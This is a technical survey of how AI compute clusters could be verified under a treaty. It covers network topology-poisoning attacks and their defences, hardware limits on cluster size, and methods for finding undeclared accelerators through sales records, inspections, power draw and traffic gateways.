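In *Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (2015), Hong, Xu and colleagues listed eight vulnerable controllers. They assumed that the attacker controls some servers or virtual machines but no switches. Their defence, TopoGuard, adds two checks to the Floodlight controller.

The first is an authentication code that the controller attaches to each LLDP packet. The controller uses a secret key to compute the code from the switch's identity and port number, so a server without the key can't produce a valid code for an invented packet. The code made LLDP packets less than 3% slower to create and verify. But as *sOFTDP* (2017) points out, a relayed packet still has its valid code. If the code never changes, an attacker can also store a packet and replay it later.

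The second check labels each port by the first traffic that arrives there. Ordinary traffic from a new address makes it a "host" port, and an LLDP packet makes it a "switch" port. If an LLDP packet later arrives at a host port, TopoGuard raises an alarm, so a server that has already sent ordinary traffic can't relay LLDP packets undetected. An administrator may replace a server with a switch, so TopoGuard clears the label whenever the port goes down. TopoGuard adds about 0.02 milliseconds of processing per LLDP packet.

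Skowyra, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks*, exploited this erasure of labels. A server that switches its network interface off for at least 16 milliseconds and then on again gets a fresh label and can then pass for a switch. In their test, two colluding servers relayed LLDP packets to each other over a separate wireless network. The controller added the false link to its map and planned a route over it, and TopoGuard raised no alarm.

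### Delay thresholds

Skowyra and colleagues then extended TopoGuard. Their version, TopoGuard+, raises an alarm if a port goes down or up while an LLDP packet is on its way through it. This catches a server that has to keep changing roles, but not one with a separate channel for relaying packets. For that case, TopoGuard+ estimates the delay of each link:

link delay = T_LLDP − T_1 − T_2

T_LLDP is the total time the packet takes to travel from the controller and back, and T_1 and T_2 are the delays between the controller and the two switches. TopoGuard+ records recent link delays and flags any delay above Q3 + 3 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles of the recorded delays.

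Skowyra and colleagues tested this in Mininet, a program that emulates networks. They gave the genuine links a delay of 5 milliseconds and the attackers' private channel a delay of 10 milliseconds. TopoGuard+ found every false link. In one logged alarm, the false link's delay was 22 milliseconds, above the threshold of 14. TopoGuard+ added 0.134 milliseconds to the time needed to create each packet and 0.299 milliseconds to the time needed to process it. Genuine links occasionally took up to 12 milliseconds, so false alarms are possible, although Floodlight removes a link only after several packets in a row have failed.

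These delays are much longer than those in a data centre. Light takes 5 milliseconds to travel about 1,000 kilometres of fibre, but only half a microsecond to travel 100 metres. A relay that added less than 9 milliseconds to a genuine link would have stayed under the 14-millisecond threshold, and light can travel 1,800 kilometres of fibre in 9 milliseconds. The threshold would be lower on a faster network, but the controller would have to detect a delay of under a microsecond by subtracting measurements that pass through the switches' software.

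Skowyra and colleagues also excluded attackers with dedicated forwarding hardware, but a cluster operator has plenty, including optical circuit switches. *Link Latency Attack in Software-Defined Networks* (Soltani, Shojafar and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that got a false link past both TopoGuard and TopoGuard+ even without such hardware.

### Comparing the map with the traffic

*SPHINX* (Dhawan, Poddar and colleagues, 2015) assumes that servers and some switches may be dishonest, but that the controller and most switches are honest. The system sits between the controller and the switches and reads the messages they exchange. It requires every active port to have a single neighbour and every link to work in both directions. A lone attacker who forges a packet usually creates a link in only one direction, so SPHINX can flag it at once.

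Two colluding switches can fake both directions of a link, so SPHINX also compares how many bytes of each traffic flow the switches along its route report forwarding. It averages each switch's figures over the last four reports and raises an alarm if a switch differs from the route's average by more than a factor of 1.045. If the route's average is 1,000 megabytes, each switch's average must be between 957 and 1,045. SPHINX detects a false link that drops traffic because the next switch receives too little.

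Dhawan and colleagues tested SPHINX on 14 switches and 10 servers. It detected a forged link 66 microseconds after receiving the offending packet. In an emulated network of 1,000 servers, detection took 80 microseconds. Three recordings of ordinary network traffic caused no false alarms, but eight large transfers competing for the same links caused six false alarms in five minutes. At its peak, SPHINX used about 6% of the processor and 14.5% of the memory.

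The wireless relay defeated this check too, at least in the version of SPHINX that Skowyra and colleagues rebuilt from its published rules because they couldn't obtain the program. The relay forwarded everything it received, so the byte counts agreed. SPHINX also raises no alarm when a new link appears, only when an existing one changes.

In *An In-depth Look Into SDN Topology Discovery Mechanisms*, Marin, Bucciol and Conti (2019) examined four defences, including TopoGuard and TopoGuard+, and found six vulnerabilities. They carried out attacks on those two and gave evidence that the other two were also vulnerable. They also found two attacks that exploit how Floodlight implements its own map. They could reduce the damage, but eliminating the problem would have required major changes to Floodlight. A verifier who relied on a map would therefore have to trust the mapping software as well as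 the discovery protocol.

### Work since 2024

All these defences monitor the servers and switches. *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning* (2024) describes Marionette, an attack from the control side. A malicious application, or a second controller in the same network, installs a forwarding rule on switch B that matches the discovery packet from switch A. B then passes the packet on to C instead of returning it to the controller, so the controller records a link from A to C even though every switch has followed its rules.

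Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization*, examined five controllers and ten discovery protocols and found all of them open to at least one kind of forged link. Their comparison of earlier defences includes these results:

| Attack | Authentication code | TopoGuard and TopoGuard+ port checks | Delay threshold | SPHINX |
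|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server invents a packet | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Switch invents a packet or report | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Server replays an old packet | Caught if the code changes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Switch relays a packet | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| False forwarding rule | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The table presents SPHINX more favorably than Skowyra and colleagues did, presumably because it is based on a switch that relays discovery packets but not the traffic that follows them.

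Chen and colleagues argue that attackers succeed because they can recognise discovery packets. In their protocol, ChameleonDisc, the controller sends an ordinary LLDP packet as a decoy and a second packet whose fields are all random. The random packet contains no information about where it started, so the controller looks that up in a private table when the packet returns. If either packet indicates that a link has changed, the controller sends a third, disguised as an ordinary address query from a new computer. It accepts the change if all three packets give the same result. If only the random and disguised packets match, it concludes that somebody manipulated the decoy, updates the map with the disguised packet's result, and looks for the culprit. If the random and disguised packets differ, it reports an advanced attack.

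On a network with 252 links, ChameleonDisc took a median of 4.06 seconds to detect a malicious relay and raised the controller's average processor use by 13 percentage points. It caught every attack in the table. The largest network tested had 816 links, and the example cluster has about 370 times as many between its racks.

Another approach puts keys in the switches. In *PathSafe* (Monaco, Antonijević and colleagues, 2025), the controller sends a probe from one switch towards another. Each switch on the way replaces the code in the probe with a new one:

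code_i = MAC(K_i; hops left, exit port, previous port and code, session data)

MAC is a message authentication code and K_i is a secret key derived from a seed that the manufacturer installed in switch i. The last code depends on every switch and exit port along the route, so the controller can recalculate it and compare the results. A device without a key can't add itself to the chain, but this check won't detect it if it carries the probe unchanged from one switch to the next, because the codes are the same as if a plain cable joined them.

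Few networks seem to have benefited from this research. Monaco and colleagues report that no well-known open-source controller has adopted any of the earlier defences.

### When the operator runs the controller

The defenses in the SDN studies mostly protect an honest controller from dishonest servers and switches. Monaco and colleagues write that little could be done if someone compromised the controller. In a cluster, the operator owns the controller and can edit the map before handing it over.

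TopoGuard's authentication code is useless here, since the operator has the key and can authenticate any packet. The operator can also change the delays that TopoGuard+ measured, or delete the alarms. SPHINX's assumption that most switches are honest fails too, unless attestation shows that the switches run approved firmware and the operator can't forge their reports.

In ChameleonDisc, Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker won't interfere with ordinary traffic, because the disruption would reveal the attack. This assumption doesn't hold for an operator, who has nobody to hide from inside its own network. The operator can stop every training job during a check and treat each remaining packet as a possible probe.

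The verifier could take over the controller's job and choose the probes itself, but the operator's equipment would still carry them. PathSafe's keys would then be more useful than any secret the controller holds. However, anyone who can check a switch's codes can also forge them, so the switches would need to sign with private keys instead. Members of a treaty could then check the same evidence without being able to forge it.

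The operator may also have the opposite aim to an SDN attacker, who normally wants to add a link to the map to attract traffic. An operator that overstates its cluster might also want extra links, but one under a cap on cluster size gains by removing links from the map. SDN software tolerates missing links because cables and ports fail. Chen and colleagues argue that if probes keep getting lost, it is correct to treat the link as unavailable. That is sensible for routing, which should avoid broken links. A verifier can't assume the link is broken, because the operator may be dropping only the probes.

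### Six switches

An example with a small network shows how far signed reports can replace trust in the controller. An operator has six switches and declares two separate clusters. Cables connect switches A, B and C to each other in one cluster, and D, E and F to each other in the other. Each switch receives a nonce and signs a list of its neighbours, with the port numbers at both ends of each cable. The GPU and switch reports from NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers can contain similar two-sided lists.

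Let m(i, j) be 1 if the operator's map has a link between switches i and j, and 0 if not. Let r(i, j) be 1 if switch i lists j as a neighbour. The verifier requires

r(i, j) = r(j, i) = m(i, j)

for all 15 pairs of switches. It also checks that the port numbers agree, that no port has two neighbours, and that every neighbour is in the device register. In the honest case there are six links and twelve matching entries.

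In the table, forging a list means producing a false one with a valid signature, for example with an extracted key.

| What the operator does | What the lists contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a link A–D to the map that doesn't exist | Neither A nor D lists the other | Caught |
| Adds the link and forges A's list | Only A lists the link | Caught |
| Adds the link and forges both lists | A and D list each other | Missed |
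| Adds the link and relays discovery messages between A and D | A and D list each other | Missed |
| Lays a real cable C–D and leaves it off the map | C and D list each other | Caught |
| Lays the cable and forges C's list | Only D lists the link | Caught |
| Lays the cable and forges both lists | Neither lists the other | Missed |
| Lays the cable and unplugs it for the check | Neither lists the other | Missed |
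| Lays the cable and blocks discovery messages on it | Neither lists the other | Missed |
| Joins C and D through an unlisted switch that announces itself | C and D both list a stranger | Caught |

When only one end lists a link, the verifier can detect the mismatch but cannot determine which end is correct. A cable that failed between the two readings would produce the same mismatch, so the verifier should first query both switches again.

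An operator that forges k switches can invent or hide a link only if both ends are at forged switches. That covers k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so forging one switch is no use. The operator can choose which switches to forge, however, so a few may be enough even in a cluster with thousands. In the worked example, one link of 400 gigabits per second joins each pair of buildings. To make the fourth building look like a separate cluster, the operator has to hide three links, which end at between four and six switches. A random sample would probably miss all of those switches, so the verifier should instead test every switch that has a port leading out of a building, and have inspectors follow the cables from those ports.

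The relay in the table is less worrying than it looks. If it passes only discovery messages, the link has no useful bandwidth, and a timed transfer like the one for accelerators would reveal that. If it passes all traffic at full speed, A and D do have a link, although the map omits the relay between them.

Hiding a link is far easier than inventing one. The operator can do it without an extracted key, by pulling out a cable or by turning off LLDP on the link's two ports, which switches commonly allow. Both switches then sign statements that accurately list the neighbours they detect. The lists also don't reveal a third group of switches, G, H and I, that has no cable to the other six, because none of the six receives LLDP messages from it.

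### Counting bytes on unused ports

Byte counts like those SPHINX uses could expose some hidden links if the switches signed them. Each signed report would need to include every port's state and total bytes sent and received, even if the switch knows of no neighbour there. A port with LLDP turned off would then show an active link and traffic but no neighbour, which the operator would have to explain.

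Running totals also cover the time between checks. Suppose the operator reconnects C and D after every inspection and trains one model across both clusters, using the low-bandwidth method that needs about 12 gigabits per second between buildings in the worked example. At that rate, the port on C sends about 900 terabytes in a week. Unplugging the cable an hour before the next check doesn't reduce the total. If C's supposedly unused port has sent about as much data as D's has received, the verifier can also infer that the cable probably connected the two.

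The operator could restart the switch to set the totals back to zero, so the report would have to include a restart count that software can't reset. The operator could also send the hidden traffic through a port with a declared purpose, such as a connection to storage, and claim that it was training data. The verifier would then have to compare the totals at both ends of that connection, which works only if the storage system's switch signs its totals too.

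## Limiting fast connections to registered chips

All the checks described so far inspect a network that the operator has already built, and the operator can defeat many of them by unplugging a cable before the check. Chip makers could instead build accelerators that exchange data at full speed only with other registered accelerators. A secret cable would then be of little use, because the chips at its ends would send almost nothing over it.

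Counting signed reports proves that an operator has at least a certain number of chips. If registered chips can't work at speed with unregistered ones, the register also gives the verifier an upper limit on how many chips can share a fast network with the registered ones.

### Fixed sets

O'Gara and colleagues credit the simplest design, the fixed set, to Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper for the US research institute RAND. It works like this:

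1. The manufacturer assembles a group of accelerators, called a pod, and authorises each one to connect only to the others in it.
2. Inside the pod, the chips communicate at full speed. Their connections to anything outside it are very slow.
3. The chips test themselves for altered firmware and for extra chips on the pod's links. If they find either, they stop working.

If every pod contains 72 accelerators, no fast network can have more than 72. The example operator could own 1,400 pods but couldn't connect them into a larger fast network, however it cabled them.

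The pod has to be large enough for inference (running a finished model) but too small for serious training. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of around a hundred chips. Developers usually train large models on thousands of chips, while some of the best models of 2024 needed only about ten for inference. Models have since grown, and developers now spread a single copy over dozens or even a few hundred chips.

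A pod can still train a model by itself, but slowly. Running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, 72 GB200 GPUs would take about 160 days to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. They would take 4.4 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### Adjustable caps

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser design:

1. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, and two chips check each other's identities before they exchange data.
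2. Each chip limits how many others it communicates with.
3. A regulator or other trusted body can change this cap with a signed authorisation. The chips check the cap periodically and cut connections if it has fallen.

A cap on the number of partners each accelerator may have does not limit the size of the network. Suppose the cap is 71, enough for a full rack of 72. The operator could replace one of each accelerator's partners in its own rack with one in another rack. Every accelerator would still have 71 partners, but all 100,800 could be in one connected network.

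The cap works if all the members of a network have to agree on one list. Let L_i be the list of members that chip i accepts, and let N be the maximum length of a list. Chips i and j may exchange data at speed only if

L_i = L_j, both chips are on that list, and the list has at most N entries.

Each chip on any path of fast links then has the same list as the chip before it. All the chips on the path are therefore on one list, so the network has at most N members.

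### Maximum cluster size

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design called flexHEG that includes a rule of this kind. Each accelerator sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor, which controls all data going in and out. By default, the processor allows only very slow communication with other chips. A user who wants a cluster names its members, and their processors confirm that they all have the same list. The processors also check that the members' total computing capacity is below a limit. This is better than limiting the number of chips because one new accelerator can do the work of several old ones.

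Petrie and colleagues propose this as a minimal rule. Other flexHEG rules would require users to describe their workloads in a form that the processor can check, which would be a heavy burden for somebody with a small cluster. Owners could also have a permanent right to return their chips to firmware that enforces only the size limit, so that a regulator couldn't keep adding restrictions.

The rule allows some fast traffic to leave the cluster. A backup can leave at full speed if only the same cluster can decrypt it, and a regulator can exempt approved workloads from the limit by signing them. The processor could also average outside traffic over several days, which would let users load data quickly at the start of a job.

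One gap is that chips can change clusters. An accelerator that joined a new list every minute could carry results from one cluster to the next, much as the optical switch combined four buildings that were never all connected at once. To prevent this, the processor would have to enforce a minimum stay in each cluster.

### Controlling the keys

Encryption can enforce the list, because a chip without the right key can't read what arrives. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets out a procedure for forming an encrypted cluster:

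1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each accelerator's secure processor works out which devices it has to send data to.
3. It asks an outside authority for permission. The authority returns a signed approval and the public keys of those devices, and can add limits on bandwidth or time.
4. The processor creates a random session key, which will encrypt everything the accelerator sends.
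5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check the approval themselves.
7. They load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

In another version, the processors look up public keys in a local table, so they need no outside approval. But the verifier then loses the very useful record it would get from approving connections, which is the layout of each cluster before the work begins.

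Each accelerator uses one session key for all its recipients because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. If each accelerator in the example communicates only within its rack, the cluster needs 100,800 session keys and about 7.2 million encrypted copies of them. The number of copies would rise to about 10 billion if every accelerator had to communicate directly with every other.

Sharing keys this way makes each compromised accelerator more dangerous, because it holds the session keys of the 71 others in its rack and its owner could copy them to an unregistered chip. That chip could then read the other accelerators' traffic or send false data in their names. Each sender could occasionally sign a hash of its recent traffic with its private key, which would expose false data but wouldn't stop the unregistered chip from listening. Switches that add up the numbers passing through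 them also need keys, so they have to be members too.

| Design | Who chooses the members | Largest possible fast network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Manufacturer | The pod |
| Cap on each chip's partners | Operator | No limit |
| Maximum cluster size | Operator | Any group below the capacity limit |
| Keys with outside approval | Operator proposes, authority approves | The approved list |

These limits don't apply to chips that lack the mechanism, so an operator could still connect those chips into a separate cluster of any size. *Technical Options* estimates that new hardware would displace older accelerators at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins work on it. Firmware updates would be faster but less secure.

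### What current chips can do

NVIDIA's Hopper generation can't control access to NVLink this way, because even its Protected PCIe mode leaves that traffic unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt it, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* gives detailed figures for the resulting loss of performance. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on one server with protection on and off. They measured bandwidth on four B200s and training on eight.

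| Measurement | Unprotected | Protected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up data from all GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% slower |
| Every GPU sending different data to every other | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% slower |
| Training step, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% longer |
| Same model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% longer |
| Training step, mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% longer |

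A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs, because the calculations ran as fast as before. Inference slowed much less. A well-configured model with 229 billion parameters lost about 3% of its speed on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four.

If training in the example cluster slowed by the 11% to 13% measured in two of the three tests, the operator would lose the equivalent of 10,000 to 12,000 accelerators. *Technical Options* roughly guesses that developers would tolerate 1% to 2% in extra cost normally, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level support. By that standard, a regulator would struggle to impose encryption on training at today's speeds, although customers who already want confidentiality would accept the slowdown anyway.

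The slowdown could be greater between servers. Protected mode prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so data has to pass through the host computer's memory and the slower encrypted connection to it. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this slowdown. They expect the TDISP standard to remove the detour once both GPUs and network cards support it.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, which encrypts all its NVLink traffic, would make a natural fixed set, but the hardware alone does not limit which GPUs can join. NVIDIA designed the encryption to protect customers, who choose which GPUs take part. A regulator would need firmware that issues keys only to GPUs on an approved list.

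### Ways around the limit

Accelerators could still exchange data through their host processors, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to the host connection. But delay would barely slow large transfers, and an H100's host connection has about a seventh of NVLink's bandwidth, which is enough for many purposes. FlexHEG handles this better because its secure processor also controls the host connection and can limit its bandwidth.

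An operator could pass training updates between sets through a few compromised accelerators, which is far easier than compromising every chip. The example operator would need one compromised chip per rack with sets of 72, or 1,400 in total. A set could send a full 16-bit update for a 500-billion-parameter model through a single 400-gigabit port in 20 seconds.

The defence is an enclosure that disables the chip when somebody opens it, or at least shows that somebody did. *Technical Options* concedes that a state can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Small sets make tampering easier to detect because the operator has to compromise more chips. If break-ins leave visible traces, inspectors who examine 300 random accelerators have a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 1,400 compromised chips. If each set were a whole building of 25,200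 accelerators, the operator would need only four compromised chips, and the same inspection would have about a 1% chance of finding one.

Training methods that communicate rarely are a more basic problem, because they need no compromised chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that fixed sets may quickly lose their effect as these methods improve. How quickly depends on the speed of the outside connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. They then trained a model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange produced a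 burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above their alarm threshold of 1 megabyte per second.

The test used small models and a simple version of DiLoCo. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify their software's readings. Image generation peaked at 0.7 megabytes per second, and loading a model exceeded the threshold, so a strict limit needs exceptions.

A limit this low would still be a serious obstacle to a large run. One update for the 500-billion-parameter model, compressed to 4-bit values, is 250 gigabytes and takes almost three days to send at 1 megabyte per second. But if the rule allows that speed for each chip instead of each set, a rack can send the update in 58 minutes. At the MIRI draft's threshold of 25 gigabits per second, the update takes 80 seconds.

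Enforcing the limit as an average over several days also weakens it. A weekly average of 10 megabytes per second lets a set send 6 terabytes a week in short bursts, enough for 24 such updates. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, may need even less traffic between sets because most of the work is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning.

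Broken parts are especially hard to handle in fixed sets. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a manufacturer can securely change a pod's members after assembly. *Technical Options* suggests building in spare accelerators. Petrie and colleagues point out that putting each accelerator in its own enclosure lets technicians swap it as they do now.

### The cost of rearranging a cluster

Legitimate operators regroup their accelerators all the time. A cloud company may rent 500 accelerators to one customer in the morning and divide them among ten others in the afternoon. Fixed sets would allow only groups that fit inside a pod. Weather forecasters and others who need large, fast networks for work unrelated to AI would have to get an exemption or buy different chips.

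Controlled keys allow any grouping that the authority approves, but each approval takes time. If an operator regrouped all its accelerators four times a day and waited ten minutes for each approval, the accelerators would be idle for 40 minutes a day, or 2.8% of the time. That is a larger loss than *Technical Options* expects developers to accept normally. Requesting the next approval while the current job is running would avoid most of it. However, no new job could start if the authority's servers failed. The authority's records would also reveal how many chips each customer uses.

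The authority could instead approve a maximum cluster size and a pool of registered accelerators for several months, and let the operator form clusters within those limits. The secure processors would enforce the size limit on each cluster and keep a signed log for the verifier. The operator could then rearrange its machines without further approval, but the verifier would learn of each arrangement only afterwards.

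## Finding accelerators that were left out

Completeness is the hardest of the four claims to prove because an unregistered accelerator receives no nonce and signs nothing. The operator can hide it simply by not forwarding requests to it. Even if registered chips exchange data at full speed only with each other, unregistered accelerators can still work alone or together.

Signed reports give only a lower bound on the number of accelerators. An upper bound has to come from the traces an accelerator leaves whether or not it signs a report: a sale, an occupied rack slot, power draw, waste heat, or traffic leaving the building.

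### Proofs of absence

An operator can prove cryptographically that a device is absent from a register. The operator sorts the register's identities by number, hashes each one, and then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating this until a single hash, the root, is left. Publishing the root commits the operator to that register. If the register contains 117 and 130 but nothing between them, the operator can prove that 121 is absent by revealing those two entries and the hashes that connect them to the root. The hashes show that 117 and 130 are adjacent, so the sorted register has no place for 121. For a register of 100,800 entries, the proof takes about 34 hashes, or 1.1 kilobytes.

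If inspectors find accelerator 121 in a hall, this prevents the operator from claiming that the register had listed it all along.

Proofs of absence don't by themselves show that a register is complete. Each proof starts from a known accelerator's identity, so the verifier would need a full list of the operator's accelerators to find gaps this way. The closest available substitute is the manufacturer's list of every accelerator it has made. The verifier could check each one against all the registers in the world and ask about any that appear in none. But if the manufacturer left a batch off its list, this check would miss that batch.

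### Matching registers with sales

Accelerators that the operator bought openly also appear in the seller's books. The verifier can compare the register with

expected devices = delivered − resold − returned or scrapped.

Suppose the manufacturer delivered 104,000 accelerators to the example operator, which resold 1,200 and scrapped 1,000. The register should list 101,800 but lists 100,800, so the operator has to explain where the other 1,000 are. This check takes little extra work because both companies already keep such records. Its main weakness is that it would miss accelerators that a subsidiary, a cloud company or a smuggler bought on the operator's behalf. To rule out such purchases, the verifier would have to account for every accelerator ever made.

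Current records of who owns AI chips are far from that standard. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters the size of the example. The verifier also can't determine which building a chip is in just from knowing its owner.

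Baker and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections and perhaps cameras and hard-to-forge identifiers. A hidden cluster of 100,800 accelerators would contain 0.5% of the world's chips, so a random sample of 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from the cluster. But with today's records, the sample would also include about 134 chips that Epoch AI couldn't trace to a company, and only about three of those would come from the hidden cluster. Sampling would work much better once the records covered most of the chips that are untraced for innocent reasons.

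The total number of chips made is easier to establish. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use. A verifier could compare the memory makers' sales with the number of accelerators that chip designers report. This comparison would be weak evidence if a state had its own chip and memory factories, because the state could leave the same accelerators out of both sets of records.

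A smuggled accelerator has a genuine key and certificate, but the manufacturer's list records it under a buyer that no longer has it. If that buyer is complicit, it can report the chip missing, or it can keep the chip in its own register and forward nonces to the new owner, as in the secret sale of 20,800 accelerators. Inspectors then discover the fraud only if they ask the original buyer to show them the chip. The new owner doesn't have to explain anything, because no record connects it to the chip. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat preventing smuggling as a requirement for any system based on inspectors counting chips. Chips sold before record-keeping began are another problem, since the verifier has to find them by other means before it can track them.

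### Inspecting slots at random

Inspectors inside the halls can check that the listed accelerators exist by picking entries from the register and looking for those devices. To find accelerators that were left out, they have to pick places on the floor and check whether the register lists what is there. They should compile the list of places themselves by walking through the building, and include racks that the operator describes as storage, spare or empty.

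If a share p of the slots holds undeclared accelerators, the chance that a random sample of k slots includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 298, the result is 95%. The table applies this to the example cluster's 100,800 slots, with a small correction because inspectors don't check the same slot twice.

| Undeclared accelerators | Share of slots | Slots to inspect for a 95% chance |
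|---|---|---|
| 5,040 | 5% | 59 |
| 1,008 | 1% | 298 |
| 101 | 0.1% | About 2,950 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,760 |

The required sample depends mainly on the share of undeclared chips and barely on the size of the cluster, so the method suits large sites. At 15 minutes per slot, five teams could inspect 298 slots in about two working days. One visit with a sample of that size has only a 26% chance of finding any of 101 hidden accelerators, but twelve monthly visits raise the chance to 97% if the accelerators stay where they are.

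An operator that learns in advance which slots the inspectors will sample can empty them, so the inspectors should draw the sample on the spot. They also need to watch the doors between halls, or staff could move undeclared servers into a hall that another team has already inspected.

The sample can't include a rack hidden behind a false wall. Baker and colleagues note that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check a nuclear facility's design, partly during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. A data centre verifier could do the same, but would have to start before the operator finished the building.

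### Power and heat

A verifier can use a site's electricity consumption to bound the number of accelerators there, including any in hidden rooms that draw on the same metered supply. The verifier measures the power entering the site, subtracts the power used by everything else, and divides the remainder by the power each accelerator uses.

The example site draws about 182 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator with cooling and other equipment included. If the verifier's estimate could be wrong by 5%, the error could hide 9.1 megawatts, enough for about 5,000 more accelerators, or 70 racks. Running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, these could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in 23 days. About 7,500 would fit within the same margin if the operator ran them at two thirds of normal power.

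A few standard electricity meters can measure a whole data centre's power use, according to Baker and colleagues, but the verifier then has to estimate how much of it goes to processors, switches and cooling. Measuring individual accelerators would remove most of that uncertainty but might require changes to the servers. Inspectors also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

Cooling provides a partial check on the meters, since nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. If the cooling water warms by 10 degrees Celsius in the example site, it has to flow at about 4.3 cubic metres per second to remove 182 megawatts. An error of half a degree in that temperature rise changes the estimate by 5%, so this check has about the same margin as the electrical one.

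The larger problem is that the same computation can use very different amounts of energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham examined how much secret work an operator could run on a declared chip without exceeding the power that honest work might need, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage. On an NVIDIA A100, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. An operator can run the declared work with values that need little energy, let the verifier assume values that need more, and use the difference for secret work.

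Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work could use a faster 8-bit format. The calculation combines assumptions that may never all hold at once, so they also tried real attacks. They ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work added, and the hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity.

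Both figures are for work hidden on a declared chip, which has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Work on undeclared chips doesn't compete for that time, so only energy limits it. On the A100 figures, a fully loaded chip could draw up to 380 watts less than its declared work could account for, with 340 from the choice of values and 41 from uncertainty about its idle power. That is enough power for a second A100 to run 16-bit work on values that take little energy to process. At worst, then, each declared A100 could hide the power use of one undeclared A100.

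The verifier can narrow this gap by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy it should have used. If the two sets of hardware differ by no more than 0.05 picojoules per operation, as Kimpson and colleagues assume, the unexplained power falls to about 57 watts per declared chip, and it takes five or six declared chips to mask the power use of one hidden chip. The margin is still 17% to 20%, so the 5% assumed for the example cluster is optimistic. Rerunning the work helps much less if the operator can secretly change a chip's clock speed and voltage, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking the clock is ready to use. They measured A100s one at a time and leave open how to extend the bound to a whole facility.

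### Traffic through the gateway

Hidden accelerators are of little use to an operator that can't get their results out. The taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose for recording a data centre's traffic are part of a gateway, placed where external encryption ends. It would handle outgoing traffic as follows:

1. The operator and the verifier each commit to a random number, reveal it, and combine the two. Neither can control the result.
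2. The gateway uses these numbers to overwrite any packet fields that the sender could have chosen freely, such as port numbers, because the sender could have hidden a message in them.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
4. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive splitter in the fibre lets the operator confirm that nothing else goes out.
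5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and compares the results.

By the same formula as for slots, checking 3,200 randomly chosen hashes would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that had misreported 0.1% of its records. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the operator would need to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Nobody has built the gateway yet.

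The proposal relies on the idea that an operator whose declared work checks out had no spare capacity for anything else. That is true only if the verifier already knows how many accelerators there are. If the building held 5,000 unlisted accelerators, every declared job could pass while those machines ran undeclared work.

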